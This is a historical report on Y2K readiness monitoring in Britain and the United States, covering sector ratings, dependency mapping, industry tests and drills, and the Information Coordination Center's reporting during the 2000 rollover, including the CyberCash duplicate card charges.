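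Britain tried to check its whole national infrastructure this way. Action 2000 ran a program of assessments and gave each sector a colour. According to Tech Monitor, blue meant no substantive risk of material disruption, amber meant the sector was on course to reach blue in time, and red meant its planning was insufficient. Action 2000 published the results on its website, and Sunday newspapers carried summaries. Margaret Beckett, the minister in charge, told Parliament in May 1999 that every key sector had an independent assessment program (Hansard, 1999). In July she reported that sectors including water, telecoms, postal services and benefit payments had reached blue (Hansard, 1999). By November all but a very few areas were entirely blue.

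The "independent" assessor was often the sector's regulator. edie's *Water industry on target for millennium* reports that Ofwat, which regulates water companies in England and Wales, rated its own industry amber in an early round. Regulators also presented the results for oil, gas, electricity and telecoms. The ratings were therefore independent of the firms, unlike NERC's figures. But a regulator has some interest in showing that its industry is in good order. A blue rating also meant only that the assessors had not identified a risk, in Hansard's wording, and whether they identified one depended on how hard they looked.

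Robin Guenier, who chaired the rival British body Taskforce 2000, called the July results a fudge and wanted the report to name the laggards. Tech Monitor reported that Action 2000's managing director had said in April that red ratings would be unacceptable by July, yet the July report mentioned only a few financial institutions and local authorities in the red. Taskforce 2000 also had trouble with old data. When it criticised London's Metropolitan Police, the force replied that the figures were six months out of date. According to Tech Monitor, Taskforce 2000 answered that the government had published them in April.

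The UK government later recommended sufficient independent assessment for any future project that depends on public confidence, and the evidence from 1999 seems to support this. The British ratings were easier for the public to use than anything the President's Council produced. However, they reported most results by sector, so customers of a slow firm in a sector rated blue might not know that the firm was behind.

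### What was known by November 1999

Koskinen defended self-reporting at a House hearing on 4 November 1999, in testimony reprinted in International Information Programs' *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations* (1999). He said that independent authorities had reviewed most organisations' test results, and that government agencies had audited some of the electricity industry's reports and found no major discrepancies. He also argued that confidentiality made candid answers much more likely. He added that if firms really had been grading themselves, they would all have claimed to be fully ready long before and avoided months of bad publicity.

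He was right that firms had admitted to being behind, since electricity companies at first reported that remediation and testing were 28% complete on average. But admitting this in August 1998 did a firm little harm, because there was time to catch up. A firm that was still behind in November 1999 had much more reason to exaggerate, and the final figures were the ones that mattered. Firms could also be honestly mistaken. When the Senate committee surveyed ten large energy companies in 1998, all ten expected to finish in time, although only two had completed their assessments and none had finished a contingency plan.

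The audits make it unlikely that the big utilities' reports of their readiness were far wrong. Koskinen told the House that 99% of the nation's electricity supply was ready, and his figures for banks and telephone companies were just as high. But he expected failures in sectors where many organisations had started late or were waiting to see what happened. In its fourth and last summary, the Council said it had high confidence in power, water, airlines, railways and telephones, according to CBS News' *Clinton Y2K Concerns*, and President Clinton said he was still concerned about some small businesses, schools and hospitals. According to one survey that the Senate committee cited, more than 40% of the country's 14 million small businesses were planning in February to do nothing. Small businesses also had no examiner to check on them.

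## Mapping which sectors depended on which

Each readiness report covered one organisation or one sector. A bank could repair every program it owned and still be unable to open on 3 January because the power was off or the phone lines were dead. To prepare for that, planners had to know what the bank relied on, how long it could manage without each thing, and who else relied on the same things. Nobody seems to have compiled this information for the whole country, but companies, agencies and trade associations recorded parts of it while doing other Y2K work.

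### Inventories and letters to suppliers

Most Y2K programs began with an inventory, which ideally also listed every interface through which a system exchanged data with others. This was hard for software. In the National Research Council's *Strategic Management of Information and Communication Technology* (2007), a study of the US Air Force's Y2K work, Mark Haselkorn of the University of Washington compares computer systems with a faulty roof that a base commander pointed out to him. Anyone could see which parts of the roof needed repair, and fixing it would not affect the base's other roofs. It was often unclear where a computer system began and ended, or even who was using it.

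The Air Force also funded and managed its systems one by one, which gave staff little reason to study the connections between them. "We really don't understand the configuration of our system of systems," one manager told Haselkorn. Meanwhile, a logistics group spent months on an inventory that even checked whether a Toyota Land Cruiser was Y2K compliant.

Organisations also asked suppliers whether their products and services would work in 2000, and manufacturers replied with compliance statements. Haselkorn discusses these in a chapter of the same study, the National Academies' *Managing ICT Risk*. Manufacturers were careful to say that the statements covered each part on its own. QLogic, which made computer components, warned that its products would not be compliant if the rest of the customer's computer wasn't. Some manufacturers also had an incentive to declare old products noncompliant,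 because customers might then buy new ones. During a two-day test at Keesler Air Force Base in Mississippi, systems with compliance assurances, including commercial software, still had date faults.

It was even harder to get answers about services such as power and telephones. In 1998, the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem surveyed ten of the country's largest utilities and asked about the status of their service providers and vendors. The published table has a question mark in that column for all ten, because they did not know whether the companies they relied on would be ready.

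Even with a clear "yes" from its phone company, a utility would have learned only that the company expected to be working on 1 January. It would not have learned how long it could run without phones, or whether its backup used the same company's lines.

### The 43 high-impact programs

In March 1999, OMB's director, Lew (1999), told department heads in *Assuring the Year 2000 Readiness of High Impact Federal Programs* that he wanted to be sure that both the programs with a high impact on the public and the systems behind them would function. OMB named 42 such programs, including food stamps, Medicare, weather forecasting and federal power generation, and later added a 43rd, the Justice Department's National Crime Information Center.

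According to GAO (1999), each program's lead agency had to identify to OMB every partner the program needed for delivery, bring those partners together, and make sure that each had an adequate Y2K plan, helping any that did not. The agency also had to plan for the whole program, which might include testing data exchanges between partners and writing compatible contingency plans.

This was probably the closest the federal government came to deliberately mapping dependencies. It started from a service and worked outwards, so a small system could count as important because somebody else needed it. The Department of Agriculture paid for food stamps, for example, but the states decided who qualified and shops had to accept them. The department's own computers could therefore all pass their tests while families went without food. Yardeni had complained in 1998 that organisations were neglecting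 this sort of dependency.

The program started only nine months before the rollover, though, and fell behind. Route Fifty reported that by 15 October agencies had finished testing with outside partners for 17 of the 43 programs. That month GAO told Congress that federal agencies had reviewed the states' contingency plans for ten state-run federal programs and found many of the plans inadequate.

The design was also flawed because each of the 43 lead agencies drew up its own list of partners, and none had the job of combining them. A telephone company that twenty programs needed might appear on several lists or on none. OMB's *Revised Reporting Guidance on Year 2000 Efforts* (1999) asked agencies to report on telecoms and buildings under a separate heading, with a date by which everything the agency used would be compliant. That was a sensible way to track repairs, but it treated telecoms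 as agency property and did not record which programs depended on them.

The lists also covered only federal programs. They included federal power generation, for instance, but not the investor-owned utilities that produced most of the country's electricity.

### Testing a trade from end to end

In an end-to-end test, staff set the clocks forward and send a transaction through every system that would handle it in real use, including those of other organisations. This can catch faults that no organisation can find alone, such as two systems that read the same two-digit year differently. GAO advised agencies to work "early and continually" with the partners they exchanged data with, because the tests needed those partners to take part.

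The securities industry ran the best-known test, which began with a trial in July 1998 (described in the Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street Firms Invest in Testing Computers for 'Millennium Bug'*). Twelve exchanges and 29 firms, which together handled about half of trading volume, set test computers to 29 December 1999 and made mock trades in stocks, bonds and options. They chose that date because the trades would settle on 3 January 2000, the first business day of the new year, so each trade had to cross the date boundary while several firms' computers were processing it. Some of the problems were unrelated to dates. For example, CBS News reported that computers failed to recognise valid test symbols and that some trades went to the wrong exchange.

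The securities industry's full test ran over six weekends from 6 March to 24 April 1999, according to the schedule given by LLRX, a legal research site. Almost 400 brokerage firms, mutual funds and service bureaus took part, along with the exchanges, Nasdaq and the clearing agencies that settle trades (SEC, 1999). They simulated 29, 30 and 31 December 1999 and 3 January 2000, and the test cost more than $100 million.

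The participants obtained more than 97% of almost 260,000 expected results, and the SEC attributed only four errors to Y2K. ESJ's *Word from the Street* (1999) says Y2K problems affected 0.02% of 260,000 transactions, or about 50. Both figures can be right if each error affected about a dozen transactions. In some of the Y2K cases, reports showed the year as 1900. Up to 7,800 other results were not as expected, presumably because of mistakes in running a complicated exercise.

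Much of the test's benefit probably came before it began, because firms had to repair their own systems to take part. The cost of $25 million per error found therefore makes the test look like worse value than it probably was. The test also gave regulators useful evidence that readiness reports did not, by showing that repaired systems at different firms worked together.

The mock trading did not test whether finance could cope without power or telephones. The SEC's list of participants includes no telephone or power company, so the lines that carried the mock trades were presumably running on the real date. Foreign firms did not take part in the 1998 trial either. Ed Post, a consultant who spoke to CBS News about that trial, asked what would happen if the lights did not go on that day, or if the fire alarms failed and the fire department would not let staff into the building.

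### Drills and contingency plans

The electricity industry rehearsed for a failure in another sector on 9 April 1999, when NERC organised a drill in which utilities had to keep working without part of their normal telecoms. About 200 major utilities in the United States and Canada took part, according to the Ohio-based utility American Electric Power (AEP 1999). Its staff practised gathering and relaying data without part of the company's main network.

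NERC's account of the results reached a mailing list for internet network operators through Donelan (1999), in *Testing backup communication systems between operators*. The drill involved 22 regional security coordinators and 2,000 utility staff. NERC called it a success, and it had found these problems:

- some of the emergency phone numbers were wrong
- some radios could not cover their area until engineers moved the antennas
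- some backup systems were so new that staff had hardly trained on them
- the backup channels became congested, so operators needed rules about whose messages went first
- some transmissions were noisy, and a small number of backup systems did not work at all

A questionnaire would have revealed few of these problems. A utility with a backup radio would have truthfully answered that it had one. Congestion is the most interesting of these problems, because each utility's backup might have worked if the others had not been using theirs at the same time. Donelan then asked the internet operators when they had last tested their own backups and whether they had any other way to contact each other.

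NERC held a much larger rehearsal on 8 and 9 September, partly because "9/9/99" had crashed some computers. Kentucky Living's *passing the y2k test* (1999) gives NERC's figures for the drill as 15,000 employees, 400 to 500 utilities and more than 1,000 substations and power plants. NERC listed "no problems reported". This probably referred only to date faults, because AEP said after one of the drills that it had found minor communications problems to fix before the rollover.

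All the participants NERC counted were from the power industry. If the telephone companies did not take part, they missed a chance to learn which of their circuits the grid would need first.

Contingency plans were the last method. Utilities had to finish theirs by the end of June 1999, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly, and NERC and its ten regional councils reviewed them. In autumn 1998, only 13% of the utilities surveyed had contingency plans for too much or too little generating capacity. Federal agencies had to submit high-level plans by 15 June, and OMB's *Business Continuity and Contingency Planning for the Year 2000* (1999) asked them to share the plans with each other. The government also had a backup in case it lost the telephone network. *Y2K Bug Doesn't Infect NS/EP Telecommunications* (Barrett, 2000), a newsletter article, shows staff monitoring some of the 312 stations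 in a shared radio network that stood by during the rollover.

Haselkorn found that the Air Force's existing continuity plans were a poor base for this work. They were written for individual units and covered little outside the unit's control, and staff could not find some of them. Most plans relied on pen and paper as the backup. The Air Force then tried to plan for whole missions, but managers tracing dependencies could not tell where to stop. For example, a base needs the local power company, the power company needs a gas pipeline, and the pipeline's operator needs telephones and a payroll.

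### Electricity, telecoms and finance

In 2001 Steven Rinaldi, James Peerenboom and Terrence Kelly published a classification of these links in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*. It came too late for the President's Council, but it gives a fair test of what the Council and the sectors had managed to record. They distinguished four kinds:

- **Physical.** One sector needs the material output of another, as a telephone exchange needs electricity.
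- **Cyber.** One sector needs information that arrives over networks, as grid operators need readings from substations.
- **Geographic.** Two sectors have equipment in the same place, so that one flood or fire can damage both.
- **Logical.** One sector affects another in some other way, usually through prices, laws or human decisions.

The best-documented link between the three sectors is electricity's dependence on telecoms, which is a cyber link. Control centres monitor and operate the grid over telephone, microwave, radio and satellite connections, many of which telephone companies provide. NERC was well aware of this dependence, the Senate committee called it the industry's most important dependence on another industry, and the April drill rehearsed a loss of telecoms. Losing the phones would not immediately cause a blackout, because automatic devices protect the grid. But GAO explains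 that each of the 136 control areas in North America has to balance supply and demand continuously, and operators need to talk to each other even more when they are restarting a grid after a blackout.

Telecoms has an obvious physical dependency on electricity. Telephone exchanges had batteries and usually generators. Each telephone company knew how long its own backup power would last, but there does not seem to have been a public list of those times that a utility could have used to decide which exchanges to reconnect first.

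Electricity and telecoms also have a geographic link. The White House's *Cybernation*, a primer on network reliability, notes that the energy industry's communications often run along the same lines and rights of way as the energy. A storm that brings down a power line could therefore also cut off the signal that would report the damage. The primer doesn't give the number of places where the two share a route.

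Finance needs telecoms for almost everything it does. In an interview afterwards, in the same newsletter as Barrett's article, Koskinen said the greatest risk in developing countries had turned out to be the connected financial and telecoms systems behind services such as cash withdrawals by card. Firms knew their own connections, and the SEC was coordinating contingency plans and communication centres with other regulators and the industry. There was therefore some cross-firm planning for this link, mostly on the finance side.

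Finance depends physically on electricity. Large banks and exchanges had generators, but a generator does not help much if staff cannot get to work or the fire department closes the building.

Power and telephone companies in turn need banks to collect bills, pay staff and buy fuel. This link was the least examined. The *Cybernation* primer mentions in general terms that the other sectors rely on financial transactions, and the Senate committee lists accounting and supply systems among those that support a utility. A failure here would take days or weeks to affect the power supply, so it was reasonable to give this link less attention in 1999.

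A year later, California's electricity crisis showed how serious such a dependency could be. State rules stopped the largest utilities from passing the rising price of wholesale power on to their customers, so they ran up huge debts, and suppliers became reluctant to sell to them. Rinaldi and his colleagues used the crisis as an example of a logical link. The problem came from pricing rules and debt, not from a failed cable or pipe, so an engineer's map of the grid would not have shown it.

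Electricity also relied on sectors outside these three. The Senate committee noted that coal supplied 51% of the country's power and that railways carried the coal. The committee saw signs that coordination with the railways, gas pipelines and telephone companies was beginning, but wanted much more so that utilities could write meaningful contingency plans.

### A blackout in invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. A region loses power at midnight. Its telephone exchanges have batteries that last 8 hours. Grid operators can restore power in 12 hours, but only if they can phone the power stations and substations throughout.

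Each sector's plan looks adequate by itself. The power company expects to restore power by noon, and the telephone company has never had a power cut longer than 6 hours, so 8 hours of battery seems generous. But the batteries run out at 08:00, when the power company's operators still have 4 hours of work to do. They cannot finish without phones, which need power, so the blackout lasts until somebody brings in outside help, such as generators for the telephone exchanges.

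Now suppose that the power company also has radios, and that with these the operators can work at half speed. The remaining 4 hours of work takes 8, and the power returns at 16:00. In general, let the batteries last B hours, let the restart take T hours with working phones, and let operators work at a fraction s of normal speed without them. If B is at least T, the blackout lasts T hours. If B is less than T, it lasts

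B + (T − B) / s hours,

which here is 8 + 4 / 0.5 = 16.

A bank in the region has enough diesel to run its backup power for 48 hours, three times what it needs. It still has to stop making payments at 08:00, because without telecoms it can no longer reach the other banks.

A usable map needs the links between sectors, how long each sector can last without each of the others, and what backups exist and how well they work. A map with only the links ("electricity needs telecoms", "telecoms needs electricity", "finance needs both") would be identical whether the batteries lasted 8 hours or 14, yet with 14 hours nothing goes wrong beyond the original power cut. Time limits would also have helped the Air Force planners who did not know where to stop. If the worst plausible outage is three days and a power station has 30 days of coal, planners can leave the railways out.

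But even this better map can be badly wrong. Suppose a date fault in one manufacturer's controllers at the region's substations caused the blackout. Controllers of the same model switch the telephone exchanges to their batteries and start the bank's generator. These fail too, so the exchanges and the bank both lose power at midnight. B is then 0, and the blackout lasts 12 / 0.5 = 24 hours. If the radios also contain the controller, s is 0 and the operators cannot restart the grid without outside help.

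| Invented case | Phones fail | Power returns |
|---|---|---|
| Batteries last 14 hours | never | 12:00 |
| Batteries last 8 hours, no radios | 08:00 | only with outside help |
| Batteries last 8 hours, radios at half speed | 08:00 | 16:00 |
| As above, but a shared controller disables the batteries | midnight | midnight the next day |

Using the map, the planner would predict 16:00 for the last case. None of the three sectors would list the manufacturer as a partner, and no electricity, data or money flows from it during the blackout. The planner would have to record which products each sector uses, including those inside its backups, and look for names that appear more than once.

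### How good the map was

Coverage was good within sectors but uneven between them. The securities industry had tested its own connections thoroughly, and the power industry had rehearsed the loss of one other sector. The links from finance back to the other two received much less attention. Earlier, the President's Commission on Critical Infrastructure Protection had spent 15 months studying how each infrastructure worked, how it might fail and how it might affect the others, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Critical Infrastructure*. But the national plan that should have followed was still unfinished when GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* came out in October 1999. GAO thought Y2K had at least forced many agencies and firms to recognise how much they depended on computers outside their control.

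The dependency maps were weaker on detail than on coverage. Published reports usually stated that one sector needed another, but not how long it could operate without it. The exceptions came from exercises, in which people had to use the backups and found that the phone numbers were wrong. If a region had lost some of its phone service on 1 January 2000, this work would probably have helped a lot, because the utilities had already practised for it.

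A fault in a product that several sectors shared would have been harder to handle. Some people pooled information about products, but mostly within one industry. More than 100 companies, which supplied over 74% of the electricity used in North America, exchanged findings on embedded chips through the Electric Power Research Institute. Koskinen recalled that the chemical industry's association and the Environmental Protection Agency published a brochure in mid-1999 listing the plant systems at risk and how to fix them. Companies that started later could then skip a lot of testing. The Air Force shared information less well, since each base checked its own chips even when other bases had the same systems.

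Extending such lists to every sector would have been difficult. According to the Senate committee, manufacturers mass-produced chips without knowing where they would end up, and a single circuit board could hold 20 to 50 of them from different makers. Two devices with the same name, model number and year might contain different chips. A list of products would therefore have missed some shared faults and suggested others that did not exist. It would still have been useful for software that many organisations ran in the same version, such as the card-processing product behind the duplicate charges of January 2000.

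Air Force staff also disagreed about whether sharing products was bad. Software maintainers wanted every machine to run the same version so they could distribute updates sensibly. A colleague in information warfare preferred variety, because if all software is standardised, "one hole gets you in everywhere". The same argument applies to date faults, although variety also makes them slower to find and repair.

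Hardly any modelling of these dependencies existed. The Senate committee reported in February 1999 that there was no comprehensive study of how many electricity companies would have to fail to endanger the whole grid, and that some experts thought a very small percentage in key locations might be enough. That question concerned only one sector, and tools for modelling several sectors together were still immature three years later. Brenton Greene of the National Communications System, a federal telecoms body, says in Nextgov's *Models of mayhem* that each sector was by then very good at modelling itself, but that predicting how sectors would affect each other was newer and more challenging. Most of the investment came after the rollover. The US government held a research workshop on infrastructure interdependencies in June 2000, according to ERCIM, and a national simulation centre began that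 year with $500,000. By 2002 its budget was $20 million, and Rinaldi was one of its directors.

Y2K could have provided data for these models, because thousands of organisations were listing their dependencies at the same time and for the same deadline. *Concepts for Enhancing Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Mussington, 2002), a study for the research institute RAND, concluded that vulnerabilities from complexity were growing much faster than the means of understanding them. Mussington drew on interviews and a workshop with people who had done the Y2K repairs, and he wanted the government to give high priority to research that produced real data and models. Most of the people who had collected such information had moved on to other work two years earlier.

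In mid-1998 the National Research Council began planning a project called "Managing Vulnerabilities Arising from Global Infrastructure Interdependencies: Learning from Y2K", which would gather data on connected systems before and after the rollover. A year later it began setting up a case study with the Air Force and appointed Haselkorn to do the research. According to the preface to the resulting study, published in 2007, he interviewed staff at two bases and at headquarters in the last two months of 1999 and went back in February and March 2000. He describes it as perhaps the most detailed public case study of how any single organisation responded to Y2K, and says that surprisingly little other analysis followed the event. A comparable before-and-after record of the links between sectors does not seem to exist.

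## Watching the rollover as it happened

By the end of 1999 the President's Council had published four summaries of how ready each sector was. It needed live reports to learn on the night whether the summaries were right. The federal government already had roughly 15 emergency operations centres, in agencies from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to the State Department, but they were built for events like hurricanes, which hit one region at a time. Dorobek's *On New Year's Eve, he'll be at the epicenter of Y2K action* reported that Koskinen thought none of them could collect information about computer systems from every level of government, private industry and other countries at once. Clinton created the ICC to fill that gap.

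### A centre built in six months

Koskinen chose Peter Kind as director of the centre. Kind was a retired lieutenant general who had run the Army's command and communications systems. He had to get a budget, recruit staff and decide who would send what to whom. He worked with 20 to 30 people until the New Year weekend, when agencies lent officials to the centre.

In July 1999, Senator Bennett asked whether it was wise to spend $40 million to $50 million on the ICC when it would run so briefly, according to Government Executive's *Feds draw lessons for computer security from Y2K*. Koskinen answered that computer networks would still be open to attack after the date change, and that the National Security Council would use what the ICC learned. Route Fifty's *Center will monitor global Y2K status* later reported a cost of $50 million.

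Koskinen also told the senators that the ICC would not make decisions or send anyone to repair a crashed system. Agencies and trade associations would do the repairs in their own sectors, and the ICC would help them find out quickly who needed help. Its formal duties were slightly broader, since GAO lists helping agencies with "reconstitution", if necessary, among them. Kind wanted each approved report to go automatically to every agency that had asked for that kind of information. Otherwise, reports could have been delayed at the ICC.

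He and Koskinen worked in a glass-walled room with 16 desks. Outside it, agency staff sat grouped by sector and read the incoming reports. They started work on 28 December and kept watch around the clock until 3 January, according to Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000).

New Zealand entered 2000 at 6 a.m. Washington time on New Year's Eve, 18 hours before the American east coast. If a type of switch or controller had failed there, American operators of the same equipment might have had most of a day to prepare, much as the aluminium plant in Tasmania had been able to switch to manual control in 1996. This warning was possible only for equipment that kept local time. Systems set to Greenwich Mean Time (GMT) all changed date at the same instant, 7 p.m. in Washington, and two of the more serious American failures began around then.

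### Green, yellow and red

An ICC contractor wrote the reporting software, the Information Collection and Reporting System (ICRS). Organisations logged in, mostly over the web, and filled in screens designed for their type of organisation. They had to report twice a day from 28 December to 7 January, and again whenever their status changed significantly. Each organisation picked one of three colours after an incident, whether or not the date change had caused it:

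- **Green** meant that the situation was still normal.
- **Yellow** meant reduced capacity, capability or service.
- **Red** meant significantly reduced capacity.

Koskinen pointed out that some computers are always failing somewhere, so "normal" had to mean that systems were working within acceptable limits. The ICC was still defining those limits when reporters toured the building a few weeks before the rollover. Without them, reports of ordinary faults from all over the country would have buried the important ones. The drawback was that small faults had no status colour of their own.

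Most federal agencies filed through the ICRS. The Department of Defense used a classified line, and the State Department gave verbal reports and let the ICC see Weathervane, a State Department system in which each embassy assessed its host country. The ICC also drew on the IYCC's Global Status Watch, where countries reported on themselves.

FEMA collected the state and local reports. Its ten regional centres read what the states filed, phoned any state that had not reported, and sent summaries to headquarters. States could gather local information however they liked or give localities ICRS passwords, and about 750 localities in 37 states and territories filed reports from 1 January. States reported separately on federally funded programs such as food stamps. According to the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, this was the first time emergency managers in every state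 had been on duty together, and in direct contact with FEMA, ahead of a single hazard.

Agency officials who tried the software beforehand found filing slower than they had expected, and some information went to the wrong places in early tests. The Senate committee says there were more problems in a December exercise but doesn't describe them.

### Industry bodies and sector desks

For the most important industries, the ICC relied on eleven National Information Centers, nearly all of them trade bodies that had already worked with the President's Council on readiness surveys. NERC reported on electricity, for example, the Securities Industry Association on finance, the Air Transport Association on airlines and the National Retail Federation on shops. Most of the eleven worked with a federal department. During the rollover, representatives of four of them (NERC, the oil industry's association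 and two gas associations) sat in the Department of Energy's operations centre, where they monitored reports from the field and judged their impact.

The telecoms arrangement is the best documented. The National Communications System, the federal telecoms body, ran a coordination centre that took reports from 82 American and foreign companies. Companies could report anonymously and share chosen details with particular groups. The National Communications System's *NS/EP Telecom News* (2000) counts about 20 reports on the first day and nearly 260 around New Year's Eve. The centre passed a trouble report to the wider industry only three times, and two of those incidents were overseas.

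Bernie Farrell, who managed the centre, was confident about telephone networks because companies had tested them together. But with hours to go, he lacked detailed information about the readiness of the infrastructure that supported them, and he worried that a power failure might cascade into a telecoms outage. The ICC reduced this recurring gap between sectors because people following energy and communications worked in the same building and could talk to each other.

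The colours would have helped them less because, like most of the dependency maps, they didn't show how long a backup would last. By the ICC's definitions, a telephone exchange running on batteries was green until the batteries ran out. Somebody at the communications desk would have had to think of phoning to ask how much battery time was left.

Staff at the two dozen desks made many phone calls. One or more federal agencies led each desk, and some desks covered a type of program or building instead of an industry. Staff compared ICRS reports with news coverage and with what their own agencies told them, then wrote summaries for Koskinen, who held regular press briefings. When a website reported that a hospital's dispensing system had failed, the Department of Health and Human Services' representative asked the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, to investigate.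 The agency found that the report was false.

That kind of check was probably one of the most useful things the ICC did. The public had read about possible disasters for two years, so a false story about hospitals on 1 January could have frightened people. A desk officer who knew whom to ring at the regulator could find out whether it was true much faster than a journalist.

### What broke over the weekend

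During the rollover, no sector reported a Y2K error that stopped it from providing a critical service. It helped that 1 January was a Saturday. Agencies and companies spent the weekend testing systems that would not normally have been running, so they found many faults before anyone needed the systems' output.

At the Department of Energy's Oak Ridge site, staff tested the system that tracks nuclear material. One part of the software had started writing four-digit years into file names while another still expected two digits, so the files would not transfer. Staff moved the data on magnetic tape, as they had rehearsed, and soon fixed the fault. On Monday, the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago could not pass on about $700,000 in tax payments from 68 banks, out of roughly $5 billion it processed that day. It sent the money on Tuesday.

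Several of the other failures came from one fault that affected many places. Just after midnight GMT, the Low Level Wind Shear Alert System, which warns of sudden changes in wind near the ground, displayed an error and stopped working at eight sites, including Atlanta, Denver, Chicago and New York's LaGuardia. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) field staff restarted the systems. One was back after five minutes, and the slowest took 2 hours and 12 minutes.

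The FAA said that none of its Y2K problems affected safety, service or capacity. By that account, all eight sites should have reported green. But the FAA had no backup for these systems, and GAO concluded that the failure could have affected flights if the weather had been severe. The ICC could not have learned from green reports that eight sites had lost the same safety margin at about the same time.

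Ten minutes after the same GMT rollover, a weather display system that a contractor maintained for the FAA began sending data for the year 2010. It rejected information from the National Weather Service and stopped properly updating 13 stations that help pilots plan flights. The contractor reloaded the software within ten minutes, and everything was back to normal in about two hours.

The most serious federal failure was at a satellite ground station. Shortly after midnight GMT, the station could no longer process information from one of the Department of Defense's satellite intelligence systems, though the satellite itself was fine. The department switched to backup procedures and met its high-priority needs, but it operated below its normal peacetime level. The Deputy Secretary of Defense disclosed the failure on 1 January. It was at least yellow by the ICC's definitions, but Defense did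 not file through the ICRS, so the failure would not have appeared beside the other federal reports.

Other organisations kept working by using substitutes. Guam processed food stamps and five other welfare programs by hand because it had not replaced its old systems in time. The Navajo Nation's police lost seven of their eight dispatch servers and worked manually until all the servers were running again on 19 January. A bank that handled electronic payments for six Medicare contractors could not receive their files, so the contractors posted diskettes overnight until 6 January. This delayed at least $50 million in payments to hospitals and nursing facilities by a day.

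An organisation that switches to its backup and maintains service can honestly report green, though it now has nothing left to fall back on. If the same fault makes several organisations do this at once, the country is much more fragile than the colours suggest. The ICRS had a remarks section for such details, and Kind encouraged people to use it. He described the response as "mixed", with some organisations listing even minor anomalies and others reporting none or choosing not to explain.

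### The duplicate card charges

The most widespread American failure took several days to surface. Small shops and mail-order firms processed card payments with programs from the software company CyberCash, including ICVerify and PCVerify. After 1 January, versions without the company's Y2K upgrade could charge a customer twice for one purchase.

CyberCash had known about the fault for about a year, and the upgrade was free. According to GAO, the company said it told users in February 1999 that they would need to upgrade. A CyberCash executive gave a slightly different account in Computerworld's *Merchants without Y2K fix may double bill*, saying the company posted information on its website in December 1998 and sent postcards to registered users. By either account, merchants had at least ten months to upgrade, and more than 7,000 did not.

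Some merchants had probably never been warned, because many shops bought the software through resellers and CyberCash may not have known who they were. Rudy Socha, who ran an online collectibles business in Ohio, told Computerworld that neither CyberCash nor his reseller had warned him. CyberCash said it had notified its resellers, but Socha's reseller said it had received nothing. When Socha tried the fix, it did not work. He could not leave a message with technical support until the Friday, and on the Sunday he learned that nobody there worked weekends. ClickZ's *The Y2K Bug Was in the Channel* also traced the problem to the way merchants had acquired their payment systems, and gave a lower estimate of about 6,000 stores.

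On 6 January the card companies reported to financial regulators that the fault had produced more than 470,000 duplicate transactions, or about 67 for each merchant. The companies stopped settling payments for the affected merchants until the merchants upgraded. More than 5,800 had upgraded by 19 January, and a week later two major card companies said they had corrected the vast majority of the duplicates.

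Visa's figures help explain why nobody saw an emergency. Visa processed about 100 million transactions a day, and after the rollover its double billings rose from the usual 3,000 a day to about 6,000, or from 0.003% to 0.006% of transactions. That increase would add only about 18,000 by 6 January, which is hard to reconcile with the total of 470,000. Other card companies may have had many more, or Visa's spokesman may have spoken before the count was complete. Even if all 470,000 had been Visa payments, they would have been less than 0.1% of its transactions in those six days.

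Suppose that everyone involved had reported to the ICC promptly and honestly between 1 and 5 January:

| Who | What they could see | Likely report to the ICC |
|---|---|---|
| A small shop | sales going through as usual | none, because small shops did not file |
| National Retail Federation | shops open and taking cards | green |
| Card companies | a few more double billings than usual | green, through finance officials |
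| CyberCash | calls from merchants with old software | none, because it belonged to no reporting sector |

Nobody in the table has lost service, so nobody has a reason to report yellow. The company that best understood the fault, and could have listed at least its registered users, was not part of the reporting network. The ICC had a desk for finance and another for small business, and the fault did not clearly belong to either. Its cyber-assurance desk might have been the natural place for a software product, but computer security bodies ran that desk and were probably looking for attacks.

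GAO does not say whether the ICC heard about the duplicates before the regulators did. The Federal Reserve led the finance desk, so the ICC could have heard through that desk on 6 January, when the fault had been active for most of a week and ICRS reporting had one day left.

Sorting failures by sector also makes a shared cause harder to recognise afterwards. The Senate committee's final report listed glitches by industry and put the duplicate charges from CyberCash software under finance. Under general business, it listed retailers who had not updated ICVerify and could not settle their day's card payments after closing. ICVerify was a CyberCash product, but the list does not connect the two entries, so a reader would take them for separate minor problems.

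Medicare had a similar experience when hospitals and other providers with old software sent claims dated 1900 or 2099. One contractor received about 11,000 of these in the first two weeks of January and quietly corrected the dates until Medicare's managers told it to stop. GAO later reported that by mid-February, 45 contractors had received at least 50,475 such claims from 872 submitters. By then, full ICRS reporting had been over for more than a month. Each provider's systems probably seemed to be working, and the pattern became clear only once someone added up the rejected claims.

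Florida and Kentucky may be another example. In both states, a fault in the automated phone line for unemployment claims turned away people who had earned money in 1999. The faults affected about 100 people in Florida and fewer than 50 in Kentucky. GAO does not say whether the two states used the same software. Someone looking for shared faults would have asked that first, because other states might have been using the same software.

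It would be unfair to fault the ICC for being slow to notice the duplicate card charges. Kind's staff were looking for disruptions on a national scale, and GAO says nobody expected them to record every incident. The card industry handled the charges without federal help. Visa was already counting double billings every day and knew the usual number, which is a much better way to catch this kind of error than asking shops whether they are open. But if a shared fault had corrupted something more important than card bills while leaving the systems running, the ICC would probably have been just as slow to notice it.

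Repair times depended largely on who held the software. One contractor handled the weather display and fixed it for all 13 stations in about two hours. The wind-shear systems needed a restart at each of the eight sites, and the FAA knew where those sites were. CyberCash's software was on thousands of computers, and the company could not reach all of their owners. Some merchants had still not heard from anyone by 19 January.

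### How well the ICC did

GAO placed observers at the ICC, FEMA's ten regional centres and other federal agencies over the rollover weekend, and concluded that the reporting process "generally worked as expected". It had reservations about what organisations chose to report. Koskinen had said on 3 January that some private companies were "probably" having computer glitches and not telling the government, and GAO agreed that the ICC was unlikely to have heard of every error.

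The Senate committee judged that the ICC appeared to have accomplished its mission, despite the late start and software trouble in December. It particularly liked having senior officials from many agencies in one place, which it thought would have saved time in a real crisis. It noted that many of the organisations sending in reports did not normally report incidents as they happened and had to learn how. The committee had a stake in this judgment, since its staff had worked at a desk in the ICC during the rollover. In GCN's *Y2K center closes; calls for IT security site go unheeded* (2000), Jeffrey Hunker, the National Security Council's senior director for critical infrastructure, called the ICC an effective central point for coordination, though the government had shut it by that summer.

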